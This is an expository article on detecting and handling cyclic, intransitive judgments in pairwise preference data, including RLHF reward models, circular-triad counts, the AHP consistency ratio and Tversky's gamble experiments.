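# Detecting and resolving intransitive judgments in human preference data

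## Cyclic judgments and where they come from

Companies that train chatbots pay people to compare the chatbots' answers. Suppose a rater compares three answers, A, B and C, two at a time, to a question about getting red wine out of a carpet. She prefers A to B, then B to C, and a few minutes later C to A. Each choice looks unremarkable on its own, but together they leave no best answer, because she preferred another answer to each one.

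Each of her choices is a pairwise comparison, a judgment of which of two options is better, sometimes with a statement of how much better. Psychologists collect such comparisons to study motives, and health economists collect them to put values on treatments. AI developers use them for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. Rating scales vary. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces a choice. Developers commonly reduce even graded ratings to a binary signal, with one output chosen and the other rejected.

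Preferences are transitive if whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Transitivity of Preferences*, by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, applies this definition to groups and societies as well as to individuals. A cycle is a set of comparisons that leads back to its start, and the rater above has produced the smallest kind, a circular triad. In *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025), a chain of "at least as good as" judgments that returns to its start counts as a cycle if at least one step is a strict preference. By that definition, a rater who calls A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefers A to C has also made a cycle.

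A contradictory judgment is simpler than a cycle. The rater gives different answers to the same question, or to two questions with the same meaning. Detecting a contradiction requires asking twice, but a cycle can appear in data with no repeated questions. Cycles are therefore useful for checking data that was collected without a planned consistency check.

### Why single scores cannot reproduce a cycle

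People who collect pairwise comparisons usually want to give each option a single score, and numerical order is transitive. If A's score exceeds B's and B's exceeds C's, then A's exceeds C's, so no set of scores can also put C above A. *Transitivity, contextuality and decision making* states the general result, which goes back to the psychologist Amos Tversky: transitivity is necessary for an ordinal scale of utility, and sufficient when the options are countable.

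In RLHF the number comes from a reward model, a model trained on human judgments to give each output a single score. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Lambert notes that only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as the formula allows. In *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject, Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation, "not a law of nature".

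Since the formula yields probabilities, it allows an occasional cycle. If three answers have equal scores, each comparison is a coin toss, and two of the eight possible outcomes of three tosses are cycles. The formula does rule out a cycle in the probabilities, which would persist however often the comparisons were repeated. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows this with three answers, each of which beats the next with probability 2/3. Solving the formula for the score difference gives $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, which is $\ln 2$ for each pair here. These differences add up to $3\ln 2$, or about 2.08, around the cycle, but $r_A-r_B$, $r_B-r_C$ and $r_C-r_A$ always add up to zero, whatever the scores. If the data hold equally many comparisons of each pair, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 1/2 for every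 pair, as it would if the raters had tossed coins.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states this as a criterion: an exact fit exists if and only if the sums around all cycles are zero. It adds that practitioners fit the model whether or not the criterion holds. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) prove that when preferences do not fit Bradley-Terry, the best-fitting scores change with the mix of answers that the raters saw. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes a similar criticism. In the extreme case, a data set has many comparisons of A with B and of B with C but none of C with A. The fitted scores then give a clean ranking with A on top, which hides the cycle.

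Even when a single score per answer fits the data perfectly, the scores can reflect raters' habits along with any considered judgment. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* points out that raters who habitually favour familiar formats or concise answers can produce such data.

### Five sources of a cycle

Sometimes a rater means to choose A but clicks on C because the two answers have swapped sides on the screen. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked at people who had scored the same exchange with a chatbot more than once on a 100-point scale. One of them gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's prompt. They suggest that the 47 came from careless reading.

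*Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings* provides a rough baseline for how often slips alone produce intransitive judgments. When its participants compared motives two at a time, 8% of the triads were intransitive. The rate was 2.6% when they ordered ages, heights and weights, where the right order is hardly in doubt. The paper concludes that 8% is not so large. It could also be considered large, since slips at the 2.6% rate would account for only about a third of the intransitive judgments about motives.

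Other cycles start from a near-tie. B and C seem equally good to the rater, the form has no tie button, and her arbitrary choice completes a cycle. If all three pairs are that close, a quarter of such triads will be cycles, by the coin-toss count above. A tie button reduces the need to guess. In *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, 94 students compared motives and could call two equally important if they could not decide. About 60% had no violations, and the average rate was 4%. With three possible answers per pair, 14 of the 27 patterns for a triad are intransitive, so random clicking would have produced a rate of about 52%.

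A rater can also change her criterion from one pair to the next. She may prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for tone, and C to A because it is shorter. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, explain cycles in human preferences this way, and *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* lists the mixing of motivations within one test as a cause of intransitive triplets. The rater may not notice the change. When two answers are equally accurate, her attention shifts to tone, and the next pair may differ in something else. In a likely case from the chatbot ratings, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply when the question was whether Kanye is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a reader can see such a reply as balanced or as evasive.

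Some cycles come from questions on which the rater has no preference at all. Someone who must choose among three versions of "Hi there! How can I help you today?" will produce an order or a cycle without preferring any of them. Ghafouri and colleagues found a person who scored that greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The classic evidence is Philip Converse's 1964 work, in which the same people, asked the same political questions months apart, often gave what looked like random answers. Non-attitudes are hard to distinguish from near-ties in the data because both produce arbitrary choices, but a rater with a near-tie has weighed the two options and would probably welcome a tie button.

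Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 contradictory ratings of identical exchanges. They attributed 25 to non-attitudes, 14 to preferences the rater had constructed on the spot, and 4 to measurement problems such as careless reading. Only one looked to them like a real but unsettled preference. These shares deserve some caution because the sorting relied on the content of the exchange. A contradictory rating of a greeting, for example, counted as a non-attitude largely because it was a greeting. The raters also scored single answers rather than comparing pairs, although the same instability would affect pairwise comparisons too.

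A real conflict of reasons can produce a cycle with no carelessness anywhere. Suppose that A is the most accurate answer, B the clearest and C the shortest, and that the full order on each criterion is this:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

A rater who always chooses the answer that wins on more criteria can produce a cycle. Suppose A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. The main test in *Transitivity in health utility measurement* used the same structure. In it, 98 economics students chose between health options that differed in the risk of immediate death, years of life gained and days with migraine. The experimenters set the values so that anyone who always chose the option that was better on most attributes would make cyclic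 choices.

This rater applies the same rule to the same three criteria throughout, unlike one who drifts from accuracy to tone, so she will repeat the cycle if she repeats the task. Her ambivalence, the unresolved conflict between reasons that favour different options, is real even if counting criteria is a crude way to settle it. Whether a rational person may stand by such a cycle is a separate dispute. How often people have stable cycles of this kind is less clear. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) reported consistent and predictable cycles under specified experimental conditions, but Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered the data and argue that unambiguous evidence is still lacking. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) describe the difficulty of deciding whether an observed pattern is a true violation of transitivity or the result of random error.

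### One rater or several

If the three criteria in the table are replaced with three raters, the cycle comes from pooling their judgments. Rater 1 ranks A over B over C, rater 2 ranks B over C over A, and rater 3 ranks C over A over B. Each ranking is transitive, but two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 1780s as a problem of majority voting. Munos and colleagues use the same three rankings to show that pooled judgments of a model's responses can form a cycle in which each response is preferred to the next with probability 2/3, which Bradley-Terry scores cannot represent.

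In such a cycle, no answer beats every other by majority. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) concludes that choosing a single best answer therefore requires breaking the cycle somewhere. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that there is always a cycle when there is no majority winner. There can also be a cycle when there is a winner. For example, a fourth answer, D, may beat A, B and C while those three still form a cycle.

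A reward model fits cycles within one rater's judgments and cycles across raters equally badly, but they have to be corrected differently. Only a cycle within one rater's judgments can be returned to that rater as her own inconsistency. Rater 1's judgments are consistent with each other, so it would be false to tell her that they conflict. If she changed them in response, she would be replacing her own opinion with part of someone else's.

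A data set may not contain the records needed to tell whether a cycle comes from one person's judgments or from combining several people's. Suppose that three raters each judge only one pair. Rater 1 prefers A to B, rater 2 prefers B to C, and rater 3 prefers C to A. Their combined judgments form a cycle, although each rater answered in line with her own ranking. To attribute a cycle to a person, the analyst must know who made each comparison, and one person must have judged all the pairs in the cycle. Contradictory judgments raise a similar difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that in the more widely used RLHF data sets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

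An analyst who finds a cycle within one rater's judgments can ask the rater again. Users of the analytic hierarchy process, a decision method built on pairwise comparisons, do this when the consistency ratio, which measures how inconsistent the comparisons are, is too high. A rater who made a slip will probably notice it, but one who found two options nearly tied may just choose arbitrarily again. The analyst can also let an algorithm repair the data, for instance by reversing one comparison in the loop. This takes little effort and also works on pooled cycles, but the three choices alone don't show whether the algorithm has corrected a slip or overridden a conflict between the rater's reasons.

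The analyst can also keep the cycle and use a method that does not need a single score for each answer. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes models that score pairs of answers, so they can represent cyclic preferences. Munos and colleagues train a model towards the mix of answers that no other mix beats in pairwise comparison. For three answers in an evenly balanced cycle, that means giving each one a third of the time. Methods like these preserve everything in the raters' judgments, including mistakes.

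## Measuring inconsistency: circular triads and the consistency ratio

It helps to know how inconsistent a rater's judgments are before deciding whether to ask her again, repair the judgments or leave a cycle in the data. One of the earliest measures, still among the most widely used, counts circular triads. Kendall and Babington Smith introduced it in *On the method of paired comparisons* (1940) for judgments that record which of two options is better but not by how much.

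### Counting circular triads

Five options contain 10 triads and ten options contain 120, so inspecting them one at a time soon becomes tedious. Fortunately the number of wins per option is enough. In a transitive triad one option beats the other two, while in a circular triad each option wins once. An option with $a_i$ wins is therefore at the top of $a_i(a_i-1)/2$ transitive triads, one for every pair of options that it beats. Subtracting these from the total number of triads leaves the circular ones:

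$$d = \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6}-\sum_i \frac{a_i(a_i-1)}{2} = \frac{n(n-1)(2n-1)}{12}-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i^2$$

The two forms agree because the wins always add up to the number of comparisons, $n(n-1)/2$.

Suppose a rater compares five chatbot answers. A beats all the others, B beats C and D, C beats D and E, D beats E, and E beats B. The win counts are 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 26, so the number of circular triads is $d = 15 - 13 = 2$. They are (B, C, E) and (B, D, E).

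Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistence compares this count with the largest possible one:

$$\zeta = 1-\frac{d}{d_{\max}}, \qquad d_{\max} = \begin{cases}(n^3-n)/24 & n \text{ odd}\\ (n^3-4n)/24 & n \text{ even}\end{cases}$$

Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*, proves that the number of circular triads is highest when the options share the wins as evenly as possible. With five options, each option then has two wins, and there are five circular triads. The rater above has two of a possible five, so her coefficient is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

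With five options, a rater who tossed a coin for every pair would turn an average of 2.5 of the ten triads into cycles, for an average coefficient of consistency of 0.5. With nine options, that average coefficient drops to 0.3, so a coefficient of 0.6 is much stronger evidence of a real order with nine options than with five. Coefficients from sets of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

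Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, objected that Kendall and Babington Smith gave only simplicity and convenience as reasons for counting triads. He proposed counting the fewest choices that must be reversed to make the judgments fit a single ranking. In the example that number is one, because both circular triads contain the choice of E over B, and reversing it leaves the ranking A, B, C, D, E. A single slip can therefore produce several circular triads, so the triad count alone doesn't distinguish one slip from several.

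Neither the formula nor the maximum holds if the rater can declare ties. Without ties, at most two of the four triads among four options can be circular, but Kułakowski shows that with ties all four can be inconsistent. All four are inconsistent, for instance, when a rater prefers A to B and C to D and calls every other pair equal, though she may only have found most of the pairs too close to call. Kułakowski therefore defines a separate coefficient for data with ties, using the larger maximum.

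### The consistency ratio, step by step

In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), the rater also says how much better one option is than another. *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures* (Saaty, 1977) uses a scale from 1 to 9, on which 1 means equal importance, 3 weak superiority, 5 strong, 7 demonstrated and 9 absolute. Saaty stopped at 9 because psychological experiments suggested that people can compare only seven things at once, plus or minus two.

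The analyst puts the judgments in a table with one row and one column per option. If the rater finds A three times as important as B, the cell in row A and column B holds 3, and the opposite cell automatically gets 1/3. The result is a reciprocal matrix. Here is one in which A is worth 3 times B, B is worth 3 times C, and A is worth 9 times C:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3&9\\ 1/3&1&3\\ 1/9&1/3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

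This matrix is fully consistent because every indirect comparison agrees with the direct one, so $a_{ij}a_{jk}=a_{ik}$ for any three options. Here, 3 times 3 is 9. The ratios of the weights 9, 3 and 1 reproduce all the judgments. Multiplying the matrix by these weights gives 27, 9 and 3, which is 3 times the weights, where 3 is the number of options. The weights are therefore an eigenvector of the matrix, with eigenvalue 3.

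When the judgments do not fit together, no weights reproduce all of them. There is still exactly one set of positive weights, apart from a common scale, that the matrix returns multiplied by a single number. That number is the principal eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, and the AHP uses the weights as the rater's priorities. Saaty proves that $\lambda_{\max}$ is never smaller than $n$ and equals $n$ only for a fully consistent matrix. He uses the excess as his consistency index:

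$$CI = \frac{\lambda_{\max}-n}{n-1}$$

For each pair, let $e$ be the rater's stated ratio divided by the ratio of the final weights. Saaty's derivation implies that the CI is the average of $\frac{1}{2}(e+1/e)-1$ over all pairs. This expression equals 0.25 when a judgment is either twice or half as strong as the weights imply. The CI therefore reflects how far each judgment is from the weights, but not whether it favours the option with the lower weight.

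A CI is hard to interpret on its own, so Saaty compared it with the CIs of random answers. He filled 50 matrices of each size with random entries from the scale and averaged their CIs, getting 0.416 for three options and 1.115 for five. This average is the random index (RI), and the consistency ratio is $CR = CI/RI$, so randomly filled matrices have a CR of about 1 on average. Later simulations with hundreds or thousands of matrices changed the RI values, as Salomon and Gomes (2024) recount in *Consistency Improvement in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*. The examples below use an RI of 0.58, a common later value for three options.

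Saaty introduced the limit almost in passing in his 1977 paper, writing that the ratio should be very small, "of the order of 0.1". According to Salomon and Gomes, he later reasoned that inconsistency should be an order of magnitude less important than the judgments themselves, hence about 10%. Pushing it down to 1% would be a mistake, he argued, because a person who admits no inconsistency cannot take in new knowledge that changes her preferences. He also came to recommend a stricter limit of 0.05 for three options, while a CR of up to 0.20 could be tolerable in large matrices.

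One of Saaty's trials used judgments of how much farther one city is from Philadelphia than another. For six cities, $\lambda_{\max}$ was 6.45, which gives a CI of 0.09 and a CR of 0.08. The weights were close to each city's true share of the total distance. Tokyo's weight was 0.397 against a true share of 0.361, and Chicago's was 0.033 against 0.032.

### Cyclic and merely disproportionate judgments

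For three options, a shortcut gives $\lambda_{\max} = 1+t+1/t$, where $t = \sqrt[3]{a_{AB}\,a_{BC}/a_{AC}}$ and $a_{XY}$ is the direct judgment of X over Y.

If a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with a strength of 3, the direct judgment of A over C is 1/3, so the division gives 27 and $t$ is 3. The eigenvalue is 4.33, the CI is 0.67, and the CR is about 1.15, which means the judgments are slightly less consistent than the average random matrix. All three options get the same weight, just as Bradley-Terry scores are equal for a balanced cycle.

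Another rater prefers A to B by 3, B to C by 3, and A to C by 3. Her judgments contain no cycle, but full consistency requires her to prefer A to C by 9. Dividing 9 by 3 gives 3, so $t$ is 1.44 and the CR is about 0.12. Her matrix fails the 0.10 limit, although the weights rank A over B over C, just as she did. Her judgments are merely disproportionate, meaning that their directions are compatible but their strengths do not multiply as the AHP requires. If she had said 4 for A over C, her matrix would have passed.

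| A over B | B over C | A over C | Cycle? | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | no | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | only if ties count | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | no | 0.06 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | no | 0.101 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | no | 0.12 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | yes | 0.43 |
| 3 | 3 | 1/3 | yes | 1.15 |
| 9 | 9 | 2 | no | 1.49 |

The row with two 5s shows a problem with the method. Consistency would require a rating of 25 for A over C, but the scale stops at 9, and even a rater who answers 9 narrowly fails the consistency ratio limit. *Consistency of decision-maker in pairwise-comparisons* also criticizes the 1-to-9 scale because it prevents raters from being fully consistent in quite simple cases.

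A higher cut-off does not separate inconsistency caused by the limits of the scale from inconsistency caused by intransitive preferences. In a 2022 empirical study, Dhurkari proposes a cut-off of 0.50, attributing a CR up to that value purely to the scale and a higher one purely to intransitive preferences. But in the table, a cycle of three 2s has a CR of only 0.43, while the last row has no cycle and a CR of 1.49, higher than the cycle of 3s. The 0.50 cut-off may have fitted Dhurkari's participants, but it cannot be a general rule. An analyst who wants to know whether a matrix contains a cycle should check the directions of the judgments, which doesn't require eigenvalues.

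With three options, the 0.10 limit catches every strict cycle, because even the mildest one possible on the whole-number scale, three 2s, exceeds it. The limit doesn't catch every cycle in larger matrices. *Problem of inconsistent and contradictory judgements in pairwise comparison method* (Kwiesielewicz and Van-Uden, 2002) shows that a matrix can pass the consistency test and still be contradictory, and proposes a separate algorithm to check for contradictions.

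*Classifying Inconsistency in AHP Pairwise Comparison Matrices Using Machine Learning* (Bose, 2025) includes a six-option matrix with a consistency ratio (CR) of 0.09. In it, f is preferred to c by a factor of 2, and c to b by a factor of 3. Consistency would require f to be preferred to b by a factor of 6, but they are rated equal. Under the definition that allows ties, these three options form a cycle, even though the matrix's CR is low enough to pass.

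A strict cycle can also pass. Suppose a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 2. She prefers all three to D by 3 and to E by 6, and D to E by 2. Seven of her ten judgments are fully consistent with one another. The eigenvalue is 5.31 and the CR is about 0.07, which is within the limit even though she has no best answer. The CI averages over all pairs, so the seven consistent judgments dilute the three that conflict.

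This dilution probably matters more as matrices grow. *On the Convergence of the Pairwise Comparisons Inconsistency Reduction Process* (2015) quotes a simulation study in which far fewer large matrices than small ones met the limit, but those that met it contained more contradictory judgments as matrix size increased. The quoted study concludes that Saaty's test "could be unreasonable".

### Objections to the 0.10 limit

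Brunelli (2015), in *Studying a set of properties of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons*, observes that there is general agreement on tolerating some inconsistency. There is much less agreement on how to measure it or how much to accept. The common cutoff of 0.10 for the consistency ratio (CR) does not follow from the mathematics. Sato and Tan, in *Inconsistency Indices in Pairwise Comparisons*, cite one study that excluded matrices with a CR above 0.10 and another that set the limit at 0.15.

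The CR compares judgments with random matrices, but raters do not answer at random, and Bose argues that a threshold should come from matrices that resemble real judgments. Bozóki, Dezső and colleagues point out in *Analysis of pairwise comparison matrices* that the random benchmark also changes with the scale. In Saaty's simulations, the average random CI for five options was 0.472 on a scale from 1 to 5 and 1.115 on a scale from 1 to 9. The same set of judgments, with none above 5, would therefore have a CR more than twice as high on the shorter scale.

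A low CR would still be useful if it indicated that the weights describe the rater well. Sato and Tan tested whether it does in two surveys of Japanese students. In one, 370 students ranked four political issues directly and also compared them in pairs. The two rankings largely agreed for 250 students. The mean CR was about 0.2 both for them and for the other 120, and the two groups' CR distributions did not differ significantly (p = 0.64). In the other, 371 students compared criteria for choosing a job, received the resulting weights, and said how well these represented their preferences. The mean CR was 0.207 among those who agreed most strongly and 0.209 among those who disagreed most strongly.

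Agreement with a direct ranking is only a rough standard, as Sato and Tan acknowledge, and people may approve of weights for poor reasons. I would not conclude from two student surveys that the CR is useless. But the average student's CR was twice the limit whether or not the weights suited her, which makes it hard to defend a rule that discards all judgments with a CR above 0.10.

Saaty warned in 1977 that better consistency does not mean a truer answer, and one of his experiments illustrates this. Observers judged the relative brightness of four objects at different distances from a lamp. In one trial the eigenvalue was 4.39, which gives a CR of 0.15 with his own random average, so the matrix fails the 0.10 limit. The weights were still very close to those predicted by the inverse square law: 0.61, 0.24, 0.10 and 0.05, compared with 0.61, 0.22, 0.11 and 0.06.

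Researchers have responded with many alternative indices. Waldemar Koczkodaj's index compares the direct judgment with the indirect one in every triad and reports the largest mismatch on a scale from 0 to 1. An analyst can then show the rater the three judgments that produced it, which the CR does not identify. Bozóki and colleagues note that Koczkodaj's index has no validated limit for acceptable inconsistency. It also does not separate cycles from disproportion, since it always ranks three-option matrices in the same order as the CR.

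### Triadic preference reversals

Bose's alternative computes the weights from the full matrix, then recomputes them for every set of three options, or triad, using only the three judgments among those options. A triadic preference reversal occurs when the full matrix ranks one option above another and a triad ranks them the other way round.

In one example with five options, the full matrix ranks d just above c, with weights of 0.337 and 0.335. The triad of a, c and d reverses that order, giving c a weight of 0.845 and d a weight of 0.392. The size of the reversal is the ratio of c's weight to d's in the triad divided by the same ratio in the full matrix, or about 2.2. The matrix has seven reversals out of a possible 30, and the largest is 4.5. Bose's classifier uses the proportion of reversals, the size of the largest reversal and the number of options.

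To train it, Bose simulated 180,000 matrices, 20,000 for each size from four to twelve options. Each began as a fully consistent matrix made from random weights. To imitate human error, Bose then replaced every ratio above 1 with one of the five nearest whole numbers on the scale, picked at random. A clustering algorithm sorted the matrices of each size into two groups by their reversals, and Bose labelled the group with fewer reversals "consistent". Bose then trained a logistic regression to predict the labels.

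On a new batch of the same size, the classifier matched the labels for 97% of the matrices and wrongly rejected 2.6% of those labelled consistent. The CR with its usual limits matched the labels for 50% and rejected 85.5% of the matrices labelled consistent. (The abstract gives 5.5%, evidently a misprint.) Only 28% of the matrices with four options passed the CR test, and 0.3% of those with twelve.

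The 97% accuracy mainly shows that a regression can reproduce a clustering of its own inputs, because the labels came from the same two reversal figures that the classifier uses. Since the clustering defines the correct labels, any matrix that the CR rejects and the clustering accepts counts as a CR error. The clustering would have produced two groups even if all of the matrices had been acceptable, or none of them. The test used no human judgments, and Bose leaves validation on real matrices to future work.

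As Bose describes the simulation, a ratio above 1 may become a tie or be exaggerated, but it never becomes a preference for the other option. This is another limitation, because the simulated matrices can be badly disproportionate without containing a strict cycle.

The new measure can miss a strict cycle. Another of Bose's examples has six options and puts a over e by 2, e over d by 2, and d over a by 3. The CR narrowly rejects it, at 0.101, but the classifier gives it a more than 99.99% probability of being consistent, because the cycle shows up as only one small reversal. The five-option matrix above, with its cycle of 2s among A, B and C, has no reversals, because the full matrix and the triad both rate the three as equal.

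Bose's measure may still help find options whose order depends on which other options are compared, but it is a poor substitute for counting circular triads.

### Whether the CR grows with the number of options

More options mean more judgments to keep consistent, and eight options require 28. Bozóki and colleagues tested the effect of the number of options with 227 students in Budapest, who compared summer houses by how much they liked them and countries on an imaginary map by area. Each student worked with four, six or eight options. With four, six and eight options, the mean CR was 0.091, 0.103 and 0.126 for the houses, and 0.007, 0.008 and 0.014 for the countries. The increase was statistically significant, and the order of the questions made no difference.

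Mazurek and Perzina (2017), in *On the Inconsistency of Pairwise Comparisons*, found instead that the number of objects did not affect the CR. Their participants already knew the AHP and compared between three and seven objects without knowing the purpose of the study. Only 3% of the matrices were fully consistent, and 36% had a CR above 0.10. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because most of the increase in Budapest came between six and eight options, while Mazurek and Perzina tested no more than seven, and their participants had experience with the scale.

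Bose's simulated pass rates, which fall sharply as matrices grow, are also inconclusive. If every judgment carries the same amount of error, the average CR stays roughly level as matrices grow, because the random index grows along with the CI, but the spread around that average shrinks. When the average is above 0.10, some small matrices still pass by chance, but almost no large ones do. A fixed limit can therefore reject a greater share of large matrices even if the raters judged each pair just as carefully.

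In the Budapest experiment, what the students compared affected the CR far more than how many options they compared. The CR for summer houses was roughly ten times that for countries at every number of options. Going from four options to eight raised the CR by less than half for the houses and about doubled it for the countries. The response format may explain part of the gap between houses and countries, since students used Saaty's scale for the houses but could write ratios such as 1.3 for the countries' areas. Most of the gap probably reflects the difference between judging an area, which has a right answer, and deciding how much one likes a house.

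## Telling random error from a stable cycle

A count of circular triads or a consistency ratio describes judgments a rater made once, so it cannot show whether she would repeat them. To distinguish random error from a stable cycle, an analyst first needs to know how many cycles random error alone would produce.

### What a check for cycles catches

Suppose a rater's true order is A, B, C, and she gets each of the three comparisons wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others. There are eight possible outcomes:

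| Comparisons she gets wrong | Her judgments | Probability at $e = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | order A, B, C | 72.9% |
| A–B | order B, A, C | 8.1% |
| B–C | order A, C, B | 8.1% |
| A–C | cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A | 8.1% |
| A–B and A–C | order B, C, A | 0.9% |
| B–C and A–C | order C, A, B | 0.9% |
| A–B and B–C | cycle: B over A, A over C, C over B | 0.9% |
| all three | order C, B, A | 0.1% |

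Only two of the outcomes are cycles, and their probabilities add up to

$$e(1-e)^2+e^2(1-e)=e(1-e)$$

Random error produces a cycle in 9% of triads when the rater errs one time in ten, and never in more than the 25% that coin tosses would produce. At the same error rate, 27% of triads contain at least one error, so a check for cycles flags only about a third of the triads with errors. The rest look like ordinary rankings. For example, if the rater's true ranking is A, B, C and she mistakenly prefers B to A, her judgments are the same as those of someone whose true ranking is B, A, C.

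Assuming equal error rates probably overstates how well the check works. A and C are farther apart than the neighbouring pairs, so the rater should confuse them less often. If she errs 20% of the time on neighbours and 5% of the time on A and C, 39% of triads contain an error but only 7% are cycles, so the check flags fewer than one in five of the triads with errors. In slightly more than half of those cycles, she judged A and C correctly and got both neighbouring pairs wrong.

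In longer rankings too, the effect of an error depends on how far apart the two options are. Regenwetter and colleagues give an extreme example with 102 options. Reversing one choice produces no circular triads if the two options are neighbours, one if they are two places apart, and 100 if they are the first and the last.

Repeating the comparisons is much more informative. At $e = 0.1$, the chance that errors produce the same cycle on two separate passes through the triad is $0.081^2+0.009^2$, or about 0.7%.

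### Tversky's gambles

Psychologists and economists have long disagreed about whether people have stable cycles. Much of the argument concerns an experiment in Tversky's 1969 paper. He used five gambles, each with one prize, and the larger the prize, the smaller the chance of winning it. In the 2007 dollars that Regenwetter and colleagues used for their replication, the gambles ran from a 7/24 chance of $28.00 to an 11/24 chance of $22.40. From each gamble to the next, the chance rose by 1/24 and the prize fell by $1.40.

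These gambles can easily lead to a particular cycle. The chances of winning look about the same in neighbouring gambles, so someone may choose the larger prize. When she compares the first gamble with the last, the difference in the chances is obvious, and she may choose the better chance instead.

Each participant chose between the two gambles in each of the ten pairs 20 times and could not declare a tie. Tversky mixed in other gambles to keep memory from influencing the answers. He picked the eight participants from 18 volunteers because a preliminary task suggested that they were prone to intransitive choices, so the experiment cannot show how common cycles are in the general population.

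Participants did not always answer the same question in the same way, so Tversky needed a definition of preference that allowed for variation. He counted a participant as preferring one gamble to another if she chose it in the majority of trials. Transitivity then becomes a condition on probabilities, which researchers call weak stochastic transitivity. Writing $P(AB)$ for the probability of choosing A over B:

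$$\text{if } P(AB)\ge \tfrac12 \text{ and } P(BC)\ge \tfrac12, \text{ then } P(AC)\ge \tfrac12$$

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) reports that almost all of Tversky's participants violated this condition at least once. Tversky concluded that people can have intransitive preferences.

Some of these violations may be due to chance. A participant who is nearly indifferent chooses each gamble about half the time, so a few random choices can make the majority preferences form a cycle. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data with a more suitable statistical test and found only one significant violation, but a Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 again favoured Tversky's conclusion. Regenwetter and colleagues found fewer than 25 citations of the 1985 paper in 20 years, compared with more than 600 of Tversky's.

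### A transitive order that changes

Regenwetter and colleagues argue that even a statistically significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity would not show that a person's preferences are intransitive. They imagine a student who meets his adviser three times a week and offers her a choice of two places from A, B and C. She picks whichever is closer to the room where she has just taught. Because she teaches in a different room each day, her order of preference is A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays and C, A, B on Fridays. Each order is transitive, but over many weeks she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

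The student suspects that his adviser is irrational, although she applied a sensible criterion each time. This is Condorcet's paradox again, with three days in place of three raters. Someone rating chatbot answers could produce the same pattern if their main criterion changed from day to day.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore propose a different test, the triangle inequality:

$$P(AB)+P(BC)-P(AC)\le 1$$

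If a person's preferences are transitive at each moment, her choice probabilities must satisfy the triangle inequality, P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1, however often her order changes. On an occasion when she ranks A above B and B above C, she also ranks A above C, so that occasion contributes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If her order lacks either of the first two preferences, the occasion contributes at most 1, so the average over all occasions cannot exceed 1. Each triad has two such inequalities, one for each direction of the cycle, so five options have 20. For up to five options, choice probabilities that satisfy all the inequalities fit some mixture of transitive orders.

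The two conditions can disagree in either direction:

| $P(AB)$ | $P(BC)$ | $P(AC)$ | Weak stochastic transitivity | $P(AB)+P(BC)-P(AC)$ | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | violated | 0.8 | satisfied |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | violated | 1.0 | just satisfied |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | satisfied | 1.1 | violated |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | violated | 1.7 | violated |

A person could produce the first row by ranking the options A > B > C on 40% of occasions and B > C > A, C > A > B, and C > B > A on 20% each. No mixture of rankings can produce the last row. If a person ranks A above B 90% of the time and B above C 90% of the time, both rankings must hold together at least 80% of the time, so she should choose A over C at least that often. In the last row, she chooses A over C only 10% of the time.

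Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to Tversky's eight participants. Six had violated at least one inequality, but only one had done so to a statistically significant degree. They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using the original gambles, a set with equal expected values and a set with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Each student again answered every question 20 times. One student violated the inequalities significantly in both sets of cash gambles, and none did with the non-cash prizes. Two of the 54 tests on students were therefore significant, slightly fewer than expected by chance at the 5% level.

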